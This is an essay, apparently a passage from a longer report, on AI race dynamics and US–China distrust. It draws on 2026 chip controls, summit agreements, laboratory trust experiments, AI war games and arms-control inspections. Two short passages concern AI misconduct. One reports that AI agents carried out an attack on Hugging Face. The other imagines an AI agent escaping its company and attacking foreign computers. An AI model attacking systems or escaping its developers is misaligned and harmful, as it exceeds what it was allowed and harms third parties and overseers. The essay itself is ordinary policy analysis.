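Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that coordination is as hard as talk of arms races and game theory suggests. She points out that Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all say that AI poses a huge risk, and are all rich, powerful and clever. Hassabis was a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. She asks whether, if the four talked and all decided they wanted to pause, they would really fail to win over the other people they needed or to work out the verification and policing. She accepts that China's leader, Xi Jinping, would also have to agree, and asks whether anyone has tried calling him.

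One reply is that most of these men depend on others for their power. Investors, boards and employees gave Altman, Amodei and Hassabis their positions and may remove them if AI progress stops. Musk owns more of what he runs, but he too needs capital from people who expect growth. After the events of the autumn, this reply is plausible only for large sacrifices. Anthropic told investors about its delay before the listing and still raised a record sum, so an executive can evidently spend six weeks on safety without losing his backers, though nobody knows whether he could spend a year.

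Other replies concern the men themselves. People rise in their field by being extremely dedicated to progress, so they may find it hard to see that progress is against their interests. They may also overestimate their chances of winning, as governments often do before a war. A more cynical view is that they don't believe their own warnings, and issue them because calling a product world-changing and dangerous attracts investors. Musk has also already made one deal with Altman, and he spent much of 2026 in court over how it ended.

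Events in late 2026 partly tested Grace's argument. In September all four men or their companies supported a slower pace, and later that month their companies signed the same accord. They therefore agreed in principle more easily than most talk of an unstoppable race would suggest, but they did not agree on a common limit within three months. However, Grace's question was about a private decision by all four to pause, and public endorsements of a vaguer idea are a poor test of that. It also remains unclear whether they could have brought in Zuckerberg, who saw less need for a slowdown, or Trump, who could obstruct one.

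### How much the fear of China explains

In his essays, Amodei treats the American lead over China as a limit on how far American companies can slow down. He says this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a similar estimate of six or seven months, but argues that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow America closely. Chinese developers distill American models, learn from published ideas and proven methods, and sometimes resort to theft. If American companies held back their releases for six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less work to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting the compute or methods that American developers use would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

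On these figures, fear of China is a weak reason for American companies to reject a joint delay of two or three months, but a much stronger one if safety requires a longer slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with Beijing. He thinks the United States should pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail.

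## Distrust between the United States and China

The American government says that Chinese developers copy American models and that the resulting models are dangerous. The Chinese government says that American talk of safety is a pretext for holding China back. Trump and Xi still met three times between May and November 2026 and agreed on a few modest AI measures while their governments restricted and denounced each other.

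### American accusations

A few days before Amodei's September essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

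The ministry's reply avoids part of the complaint, which is about training on a competitor's model without permission. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and nobody objects to that. Outsiders cannot easily check the accusation, since much of the evidence is probably in the American companies' records of who used their models. Proof would show only that some Chinese companies had broken a competitor's rules, which is weak evidence that Beijing would break an agreement it had signed.

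American officials also object to the Chinese models themselves. In October the government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry replied that the country gives development and security equal weight and that its companies offer safe and reliable services, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models (quoted in Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). That is wrong as stated, because OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face.

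In June, a Commerce Department order cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. The order applied to citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese citizens, so it is poor evidence that Washington distrusts Beijing in particular. But it showed every foreign government that Washington could end access to an American model without explaining why.

Fear of espionage grew in November around Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive after revelations of extramarital affairs. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that one was with a former executive of a Singapore-based company under scrutiny over suspected chip smuggling, and that the United States suspects her of being a Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless" and "a smear". Nvidia said its board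 had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security, according to the newspaper's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Huang had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, so his departure weakened the case against them even if the suspicion is wrong.

### The chip controls of November 2026

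The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. In its client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, for both civilian and military purposes. The firm adds that the policy has advanced unevenly. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

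A Chinese company that the controls barred from buying a chip could still rent time on the same chip in a data centre abroad. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power was a service and not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

On 16 November 2026 the department released a rule to close the gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran. The limit is equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Developers use far more chips than that to train a frontier model. Data centres already above the limit had 90 days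 to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the department sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, which suggests that it targets AI development and not Chinese commerce in general.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law outside its borders, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The complaint about jurisdiction has some substance, since WilmerHale's lawyers also think the rule appears to extend American authority to a service that foreign companies provide in other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote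 access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Neither ministry said what that consensus was, so it is unclear whether Beijing thought Trump had promised not to tighten the controls.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. At least one Chinese scholar blames American politics for the timing, though a Chinese official could take it as an insult. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University says that the Commerce Department issued the rule hastily, under domestic pressure and amid power struggles between departments. American evidence supports him. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security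 Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split within the government. A leading Democratic senator had also accused the department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China.

The United States still lets China buy the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip, under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, though he thinks China is many years behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other cannot establish a technological chokepoint over it, which may explain why China is reluctant to buy even the chips it is allowed to buy.

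US chip controls and China's response to them form a security dilemma of the kind Jervis described. The United States restricts chip exports because it fears what China will do with the chips, and each new restriction gives China more reason to do without them. If China succeeds, the controls will stop working, and the United States will lose a possible way to verify compliance with an agreement through the chips it supplies.

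Supporters of controls can reasonably answer that the controls do not depend on trust. Even if Beijing would cheat on any agreement, it could do less damage with less computing power. That argument is strongest for people who expect no agreement, because anyone who also wants Beijing to cooperate has to weigh it against the lost goodwill.

### Chinese replies to Amodei's essay

Amodei wants to cooperate with China on AI while extending America's lead over it. In September he wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, and he also asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He hoped such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period when he expects AI to matter most to geopolitics.

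Beijing responded to Amodei's essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan observes that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy.

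The state-run newspaper Global Times collected longer criticisms from three Chinese specialists. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy commentator, found the essay contradictory because Amodei admits that he needs China's cooperation while seeking to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models, which compete with its own on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains from describing AI as decisive for the future of civilisation, because governments then treat it as "strategic infrastructure", which raises the company's valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) notes that some American investors and commentators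 are similarly suspicious.

The Chinese critics are right that Amodei wants to hold China back, because he wrote that he did. The disagreement is about his reasons. He fears what an authoritarian government would do with the most powerful AI. Xiang calls his argument groundless, but nobody can settle what Beijing would do with a lead just by asserting it. Liu and Xiao have identified a real commercial interest, but an argument that serves a company can still be correct. The Chinese objections also serve a commercial interest, because Chinese developers want to buy the best chips.

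*Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the same newspaper, Global Times, objects to the order of Amodei's steps. It calls his essay a "Cold War playbook" that would choke off China first, widen the technological gap, and only then open conditional negotiations. The objection is serious even without the rhetoric, because an agreement to slow down after the American lead had grown would tend to keep China behind for as long as it lasted. Amodei could reply that a country has more reason to bargain when it is falling behind, but the bargain modelled in *The IAEA Solution* can fail if the gap is too large.

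The commentary also concedes that AI has brought "the danger of technological runaway" and calls this a challenge for all humanity. Its attack on Amodei did not require this concession. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, although he may have had different risks in mind. These statements are modest evidence that Chinese officials do not regard loss of control as an American invention.

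### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement ruled out something that neither military was likely to want, and it provided no way to check whether either side complied.

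The next agreement came after Trump and Xi's summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. The White House did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Without a definition, a government can stay silent about an accident and say it was not serious enough to report.

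The American and Chinese statements differ even on the name of the talks. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), while Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". The name doesn't affect the substance of the talks, but the difference is a reason for caution when only one government reports what both have agreed.

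In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next step to be an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also warned that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging methods would help each government judge the other's test results better. But neither country would have to run the other's tests, publish the results or delay a model that failed.

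Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Trump told reporters that there would be "joint guardrails". No written statement issued after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had spoken of working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Its summary, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions.

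The agreement could matter if the two militaries defined its terms precisely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He said that unless the two sides define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person who has seconds to approve a target would still count as "involved". The American military is also expanding its use of AI. Frudd reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

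| Meeting or statement | Result | Place on the ladder of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Each side stated its concerns | Below the lowest rung |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear decisions, in both written accounts | A hard limit on use that cost neither side much |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Incident reports, with no definition of an incident |
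| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | An expected exchange of testing methods | Short of common tests |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans involved in major military actions, according to Bessent | A hard limit on use, unwritten and undefined |

The two governments have made progress where a promise required them to give up little or where secrecy could lead to an accidental war. None of the results in the table includes inspection or pacing, or limits how capable a model may become, so both governments could honour them all while developing AI as fast as possible. Bessent saw no conflict between these commitments and rapid development, and said that keeping a human involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition".

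A channel for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents would still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation, but only if Chinese officials believed it. They would have little time to check it, so distrust limits even this basic form of coordination.

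### How companies and governments reinforce each other's distrust

The heads of American companies cite China when they explain why they cannot slow down much. According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, Amodei said the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was that China and other adversaries might not slow down. Government officials in turn cite the companies. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier", and Trump answered the September calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way.

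The companies' argument and the US government's therefore make each other harder to abandon. A company that wants to slow down faces a government that treats the company's speed as a national defence. The same companies tell the government that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, so it has little reason to seek a limit that might end the American lead. The race can continue even if both sides act in good faith.

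Chinese ministries cited Amodei's essay as evidence of American intentions, although Trump had rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed. Two months later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips, as Amodei had also requested. The Nvidia scandal and pressure from Congress may explain the restriction better than his essay does. But a Chinese reader who had treated the essay as a preview of American policy would feel vindicated, and would probably read the next American essay on safety the same way.

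Some companies gain from good relations between the two countries. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, and Huang attended the summits in Beijing and Washington. Such companies can make a government less suspicious, but officials who distrust China may dismiss their advice as self-interested or, in Nvidia's case, as compromised after the allegations about Huang.

### Would China refuse to slow down?

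As far as the public record shows, the United States has never offered China a mutual limit on the pace of AI development, so China has not refused one. People who say China would never agree to slow down seldom specify what it has refused. It has rejected the distillation charges, the chip controls and the essay in which Amodei combined pacing with measures to widen the American lead. It has accepted a dialogue, an incident channel and, according to Bessent, a limit on military AI.

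Washington could hardly offer Beijing mutual restraint while its own policy is to go faster. Trump imposes no limit on American companies and has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Xi would be restraining Chinese developers in exchange for restraint that no American law requires. Lee asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power, and no published offer addresses this. Amodei has set out levels of possible agreement with Beijing, but he cannot offer any of them on behalf of the United States.

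Trump's remarks after Shenzhen leave some room for an offer. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A common set of tests might meet that condition, though a pause of several months might not.

There are still reasons to expect China to refuse a pause. It is behind the United States, and in some models of the race the trailing country has the most to gain from breaking a pause. Xi has promoted China as a pioneer of open-source AI, so he might resist any limit on releasing open-weight models. Beijing has not publicly offered to slow down, and its calls for cooperation require no sacrifice while it is the one seeking to have restrictions removed.

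Washington could learn more about Beijing by making it an offer than by arguing further about its character. It could propose, for example, that both countries delay training above a certain level, subject to inspection, while leaving the chip controls as they are. If Beijing refused, the reason might be rivalry, distrust of the inspectors, or resentment of the controls. A second offer that relaxed some controls would help to distinguish between these. An immediate acceptance would also be ambiguous, since a government that expected to cheat might accept too.

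### What official statements leave unknown

Public statements are a poor guide to what either government would accept in private. Chinese ministries often use the same phrases for different disputes, which makes it hard to tell a routine protest from a change of policy. In November, for example, both the foreign and commerce ministries accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. A threat of countermeasures may be a plan, a bargaining position or an effort to look firm before a summit.

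American statements have the opposite problem, because they vary so much. Within about a week in November, the administration announced new restrictions on China, "joint guardrails" with China, and a determination to stay ahead of it. Bessent, who was closely involved in all three, may see controls and talks as parts of one strategy, in which the United States limits what China can build while reducing the danger of an accident. Chinese officials may see the talks as cover for the controls, and his words are consistent with either reading.

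The Shenzhen agreement's absence from the written statements is also hard to interpret. The two sides may have disagreed about it, their militaries may have wanted flexibility, or officials may not yet have worked out the details. If either side later denies the agreement, there is no joint text to settle what the presidents agreed.

How the governments act when a promise becomes inconvenient will be better evidence. The incident channel will provide some, because a government that reports an accident its rival would never have discovered is keeping its promise to its own disadvantage. Publicising such a report would probably discourage the next one, so the public may not learn of it even if the channel works.

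## What experiments and war games show about trust and enforcement

In a laboratory, researchers can set participants' payoffs, which nobody can measure for a chief executive or a president. They can make cooperation everyone's best choice and see whether suspicion alone prevents it. They can also add a penalty or a contract and see how it affects trust.

### Suspicion without a conflict of interest

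*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes such a game, played by 107 students in groups of 14 to 16. In each of ten rounds, every student privately chose a number from 1 to 7. A student's pay in dollars was 0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (the student's own number). Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

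This is an assurance game with many players. Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the students knew the payoffs and were uncertain only about one another's choices.

In the first round, nearly a third of the students chose 7 and only two chose 1. Within a few rounds the lowest number in every group had fallen to 1, and by the end 72% of the students were choosing 1. Most pairs that stayed together reached 7, but students who changed partners each round did not settle on 7.

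The number of players explains much of the difference. Choosing 1 always pays 70 cents, so choosing 7 is better only if the chance that everyone else will choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, a player has to be 50% sure of one partner, but in a group of 15, a player who judges the others independently has to be about 95% sure of each of the other 14. The American frontier has about six companies, fewer than in these groups, but other experimenters have found that coordination tends to break down with more than three players.

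Later experiments suggest some remedies, one of which is giving players more time. *Do we all coordinate in the long run* describes an experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998) in which only one group in six reached the best outcome over ten rounds, but five in six did when they played for longer. Patient players can accept losses for a few rounds while they wait for the others to follow, but a developer that expects a rival's lead to become permanent would be less patient.

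Another remedy is to start with a few members and add others gradually. Experimenters have built large, cooperative groups this way, but only when newcomers could see how the group had behaved before they joined. By analogy, two or three companies might begin an agreement and admit others later, provided they kept a record that the others could check.

Players also do better when they can choose their partners. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, even large groups reached the best outcome when they could do so, and players earned 40% to 60% more than those without a choice. The threat of exclusion kept people cooperating. But an excluded player in the laboratory can no longer hurt the group, whereas a developer left out of a pacing agreement could still build a model that endangers everyone. Exclusion would work better for an exchange of safety research, because members could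 stop sharing with a company that contributed nothing.

Even promises that nobody can enforce have some effect. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007) studied a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. Players trusted each other more and kept more of their agreements when they could talk first. They did best when they reached agreement in words rather than only exchanging proposed numbers. Private conversations between executives could therefore be more useful than game theory implies, though the players had much less to gain by lying than an AI developer has.

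### Different readings of the same signal

Costly signals, which are meant to reassure rivals, may work least well on the most suspicious ones. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public, set in the context of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Participants who needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their opinion of Iran in response to concessions. More suspicious participants were largely unmoved, so the signal widened the gap between the two groups' opinions.

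This is a problem for any developer or government that hopes to prove its good faith by making a sacrifice. In the models described earlier, the recipient can work out how much the sender gave up and who else would have been willing to do the same. If Kertzer and colleagues are right, the recipient's existing opinion affects that judgment. A longer delay by Anthropic might not have persuaded the commenter who suspected the actual delay was an ordinary gap between training stages, because a sceptic can always find another motive. Evidence that leaves less room for interpretation, such as an inspector's record of what the company's computers were doing, might work better.

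Politicians do respond to costly signals, however. In an experiment reported in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested two kinds of signal on members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset: spending resources up front, and making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. Both made leaders and ordinary citizens think a country more determined. How far the leaders believed the signals depended on their views on foreign policy. But these signals showed a willingness to fight, and a politician who readily believes a threat may still doubt an offer of restraint.

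### Who will pay for penalties

Distrustful people may be unwilling to cooperate but willing to pay to make others cooperate. Toshio Yamagishi, a Japanese social psychologist, tested this in an experiment published in 1986. He gave money to the members of four-person groups, who could keep it or contribute it to the group. He doubled each contribution and divided it among the other three members, which made the choice a prisoner's dilemma. In some groups, members could also pay into a fund used to fine whoever had contributed least.

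Without the fund for penalties, people who had scored low on a test of trust contributed less than the others, but they paid more into the fund than trusting people did. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 four-person groups in the United States, and his main findings held. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese participants and cooperated more when there were no penalties. He had also predicted that the two nationalities would differ in how much they paid for penalties, but they did not. Differences in trust between individuals may therefore be a poor guide to how two countries would differ.

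These results are encouraging because they suggest that distrust can increase demand for inspection. OpenAI and Anthropic distrust each other, and both have supported outside auditors. But Yamagishi's participants could trust the experimenter to collect the fines honestly. Developers would have to agree on an inspector, and they might distrust the inspector as much as they distrust one another.

Penalties can raise cooperation. In one experiment, group members could pay to fine one another, and 82.5% of them contributed everything they had in the final round, although purely selfish people would have contributed nothing. Balliet and Van Lange combined 83 studies of this kind, with 7,361 participants in 18 societies, and found that punishment increased cooperation more in societies where trust was high. They suggest that people in such societies may count on one another both to contribute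 and to punish those who don't.

This finding seems to conflict with Yamagishi's. The people who distrust others most are the most willing to pay for penalties, yet penalties help least in societies where distrust is common. Both can be true, because one result compares individuals and the other compares countries, which differ in many ways besides trust. It may also matter who imposes the penalty. When participants punish each other directly, the person fined may see the fine as an attack. A penalty from an independent inspector might not be seen that way, but new chip controls imposed by a rival government in response to a breach probably would be.

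### Whether enforcement displaces trust

In 2002, Deepak Malhotra of Harvard Business School and Keith Murnighan of Northwestern University published experiments on how contracts affect trust. Some participants could use binding contracts, which enforced cooperation, and others could use non-binding ones, which amounted to promises. When the researchers took the contracts away, people who had relied on binding contracts trusted their partners less than people who had relied on promises.

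Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* gives the example of two competing companies that agree not to use a cheap but polluting manufacturing process. If they rely on each other's word and both keep it, their chief executives begin to trust each other, but if they sign a contract, each assumes that only the contract stops the other from using the process.

The same could happen with pacing. When Anthropic chose to wait before using new models for research, its competitors learned something about its intentions, if they believed it. If Congress made every developer wait, competitors would learn only that Anthropic obeys the law. If a later Congress repealed that law, the companies would have little reason to expect restraint from one another.

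Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* lists several other studies in which enforcement mechanisms weakened people's own motivation to cooperate. In one, players in a trust game who threatened to fine a partner for returning too little money got less back than those who made no threat.

Research on real companies points the other way. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* describes a study by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, who found that companies with more detailed contracts also had closer and more cooperative relationships. Contracts may help by clarifying what each side has to do and giving the partners a chance to learn about each other. But companies that already trust each other may also be more willing to negotiate a detailed contract, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be.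 Companies often use contracts and personal relationships together, according to Lumineau's *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (2017), and scholars still disagree about how each affects the other.

Another experiment varied both trust and the means of enforcing contracts. Better enforcement led to large gains from trade when people trusted one another, and more trust led to large gains only when people had some means of enforcement. In that setting, neither was a good substitute for the other. A treaty with excellent inspections might therefore achieve less between hostile parties than its designers expect, and friendlier relations between the United States and China might achieve little if neither side could check what the other did.

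The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured trust at different times. Malhotra and Murnighan measured it after contracts were removed, while Poppo and Zenger studied companies whose contracts were still in force. Lower trust after inspection ends would hardly matter if inspection lasted as long as the danger, but it would matter a great deal if a new president could withdraw from the agreement or a company could rewrite its policy. Leaders such as Altman and Amodei also have less trust for enforcement to displace than strangers in an experiment, who start with no grievances.

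The experiments also suggest a way to limit the damage. If the law set a minimum and inspectors reported what companies did beyond it, rivals could still learn who was willing to hold back voluntarily. Such reports would help build trust that might survive a change in the law. However, no experiment described here tested this combination, and companies would have an incentive to volunteer whatever was easiest for them.

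### How far students resemble executives

A student in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment could earn at most $13 over ten rounds. Executives and presidents have far more at stake, which might make them try harder to coordinate or make them more afraid of being let down. The small payments are therefore a reason to doubt that the results apply to these leaders, but it's unclear whether they would coordinate better or worse than the students did.

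Other differences have clearer effects. Cooperation was harder for the students because they could not talk, while executives can telephone one another and negotiate for months. It was easier because the students knew one another's payoffs and none of them stood to gain by cheating. Executives disagree about how dangerous AI is and suspect that some of their rivals simply want to win. The experiment shows that distrust can be enough to prevent cooperation, but gives little evidence of how often it is the main obstacle in a real industry.

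Companies and governments also make decisions in groups. Tabero (2023) found that teams did better than individuals in a game about contributing to a common fund when penalties were available. The teams chose higher penalties under a formal scheme, and under an informal one they directed their punishment at low contributors. Deliberation seems to have helped, and it might also help a company's board see the value of a common rule more readily than one person would, though the teams in the experiment did not answer to shareholders.

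The philosopher Francesco Guala (2010) accepts that people cooperate more in laboratory experiments when they can punish others at some loss to themselves, but he finds little evidence that such punishment is important outside the laboratory. He argues that the institutions communities develop themselves usually rely on punishments that do little harm to the punisher, and on members expecting to keep dealing with one another. An American president might decide not to punish China for a hidden training run if doing so meant cutting off trade. Smaller penalties, such as losing access to shared safety research, would be easier to impose but would also deter less.

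### Intelligence Rising

War games avoid some of these problems because people with relevant knowledge play as teams, negotiate and face a realistic situation. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the US and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

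The players included staff of AI companies and think tanks, students, and members of the effective altruism community, many of whom worry about AI risk. In at least 10 games, more than half the players already worked on AI development or governance. In each turn, which represented about two years, every team chose up to two policy actions and decided how to spend its research budget, and it could keep either decision secret. The facilitator then announced the results, sometimes after rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game was "radically transformative AI", which changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

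Teams in only a few of the war games agreed to slow AI development or pursue it jointly. Afterward, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply. The more effort the teams had put into verification, the harder it was to cheat, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated anyway. Companies in the games also told governments how important safety was and then neglected it in their own research. Audits could have exposed this, but players rarely prioritized them.

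Cooperation usually came after a government nationalised its companies or partnered with them. Agreements that teams rushed to draft late in a game often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think teams had the best chance of success when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on rigorous verification. They also found that games often went better when players paused before reaching the most advanced AI. But no team that was ready to deploy such a system delayed it because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

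In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leading side to stop it from deploying its system. The losing players feared what the winner would do with its power, so they distrusted its aims rather than its honesty. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires the states to agree beforehand that each will keep its independence and form of government, whoever wins. They concede that nobody knows how to make the winner keep that promise once it has the technology.

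The game is better evidence of how a race can go wrong than of how often it will. Its designers set it up so that companies would race unless governments acted, and they describe it as implicitly zero-sum. They also ran the 43 games, decided what happened in them and wrote the analysis, and only 17 of the games have written records. Players who raced may therefore have been following the game's rules rather than showing what real executives would do. Still, even players who were worried about AI raced once they played a company.

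The games' portrayal of China is even less reliable, because most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans. They usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and Chinese companies as loyal to their government, while American companies often deceived theirs. These portrayals show what Western players expect of China, or perhaps hope for, and are weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

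Players may also be more willing to cheat because they know the game ends soon after someone deploys the most advanced AI, so they won't face later consequences for breaking a promise. Real leaders normally have to deal with the reactions of those they betray, unless they expect to win a permanent lead. The negotiations that facilitators saw late in the game usually failed to satisfy both governments, which is a reason to agree on checks while the parties still expect to need one another.

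## How rivals cooperated in arms control, nuclear power and finance

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. American power companies have inspected one another's reactors since the early 1980s, and American banks open their books to examiners who also inspect their competitors. These rivals did not have to trust one another first, because they could check what the others did and someone could punish a breach. The treaty banning biological weapons provided neither safeguard, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for well over a decade.

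### Missiles that inspectors could count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, it was the first time the two countries had agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals and to use extensive on-site inspections.

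The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other data on their missiles, and inspectors visited the sites to check the inventory. They also watched the missiles being destroyed. Roland Lajoie, who led the American inspectors, recalls in *The INF Treaty* that his team had complete access to the missiles at one Soviet test site. The Soviet crew had opened both ends of each canister so that the Americans could take measurements and confirm that the missile inside was an SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads.

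According to a history of the inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 by May 1991. American inspectors had carried out more than 400 inspections and Soviet inspectors more than 230.

Agreeing on the inspections was difficult. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes how the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, American negotiators asked for access to only one missile factory. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. They knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some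 violations. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals objected more to hide incompetence than to protect military power.

The right to inspect sites under the treaty expired in 2001. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* reports that the United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019. Russia denied the charge. Inspectors visited only declared sites, so they might have missed a new missile even if inspections had continued. But the treaty's best-documented success came while inspections were under way.

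### A ban without inspectors

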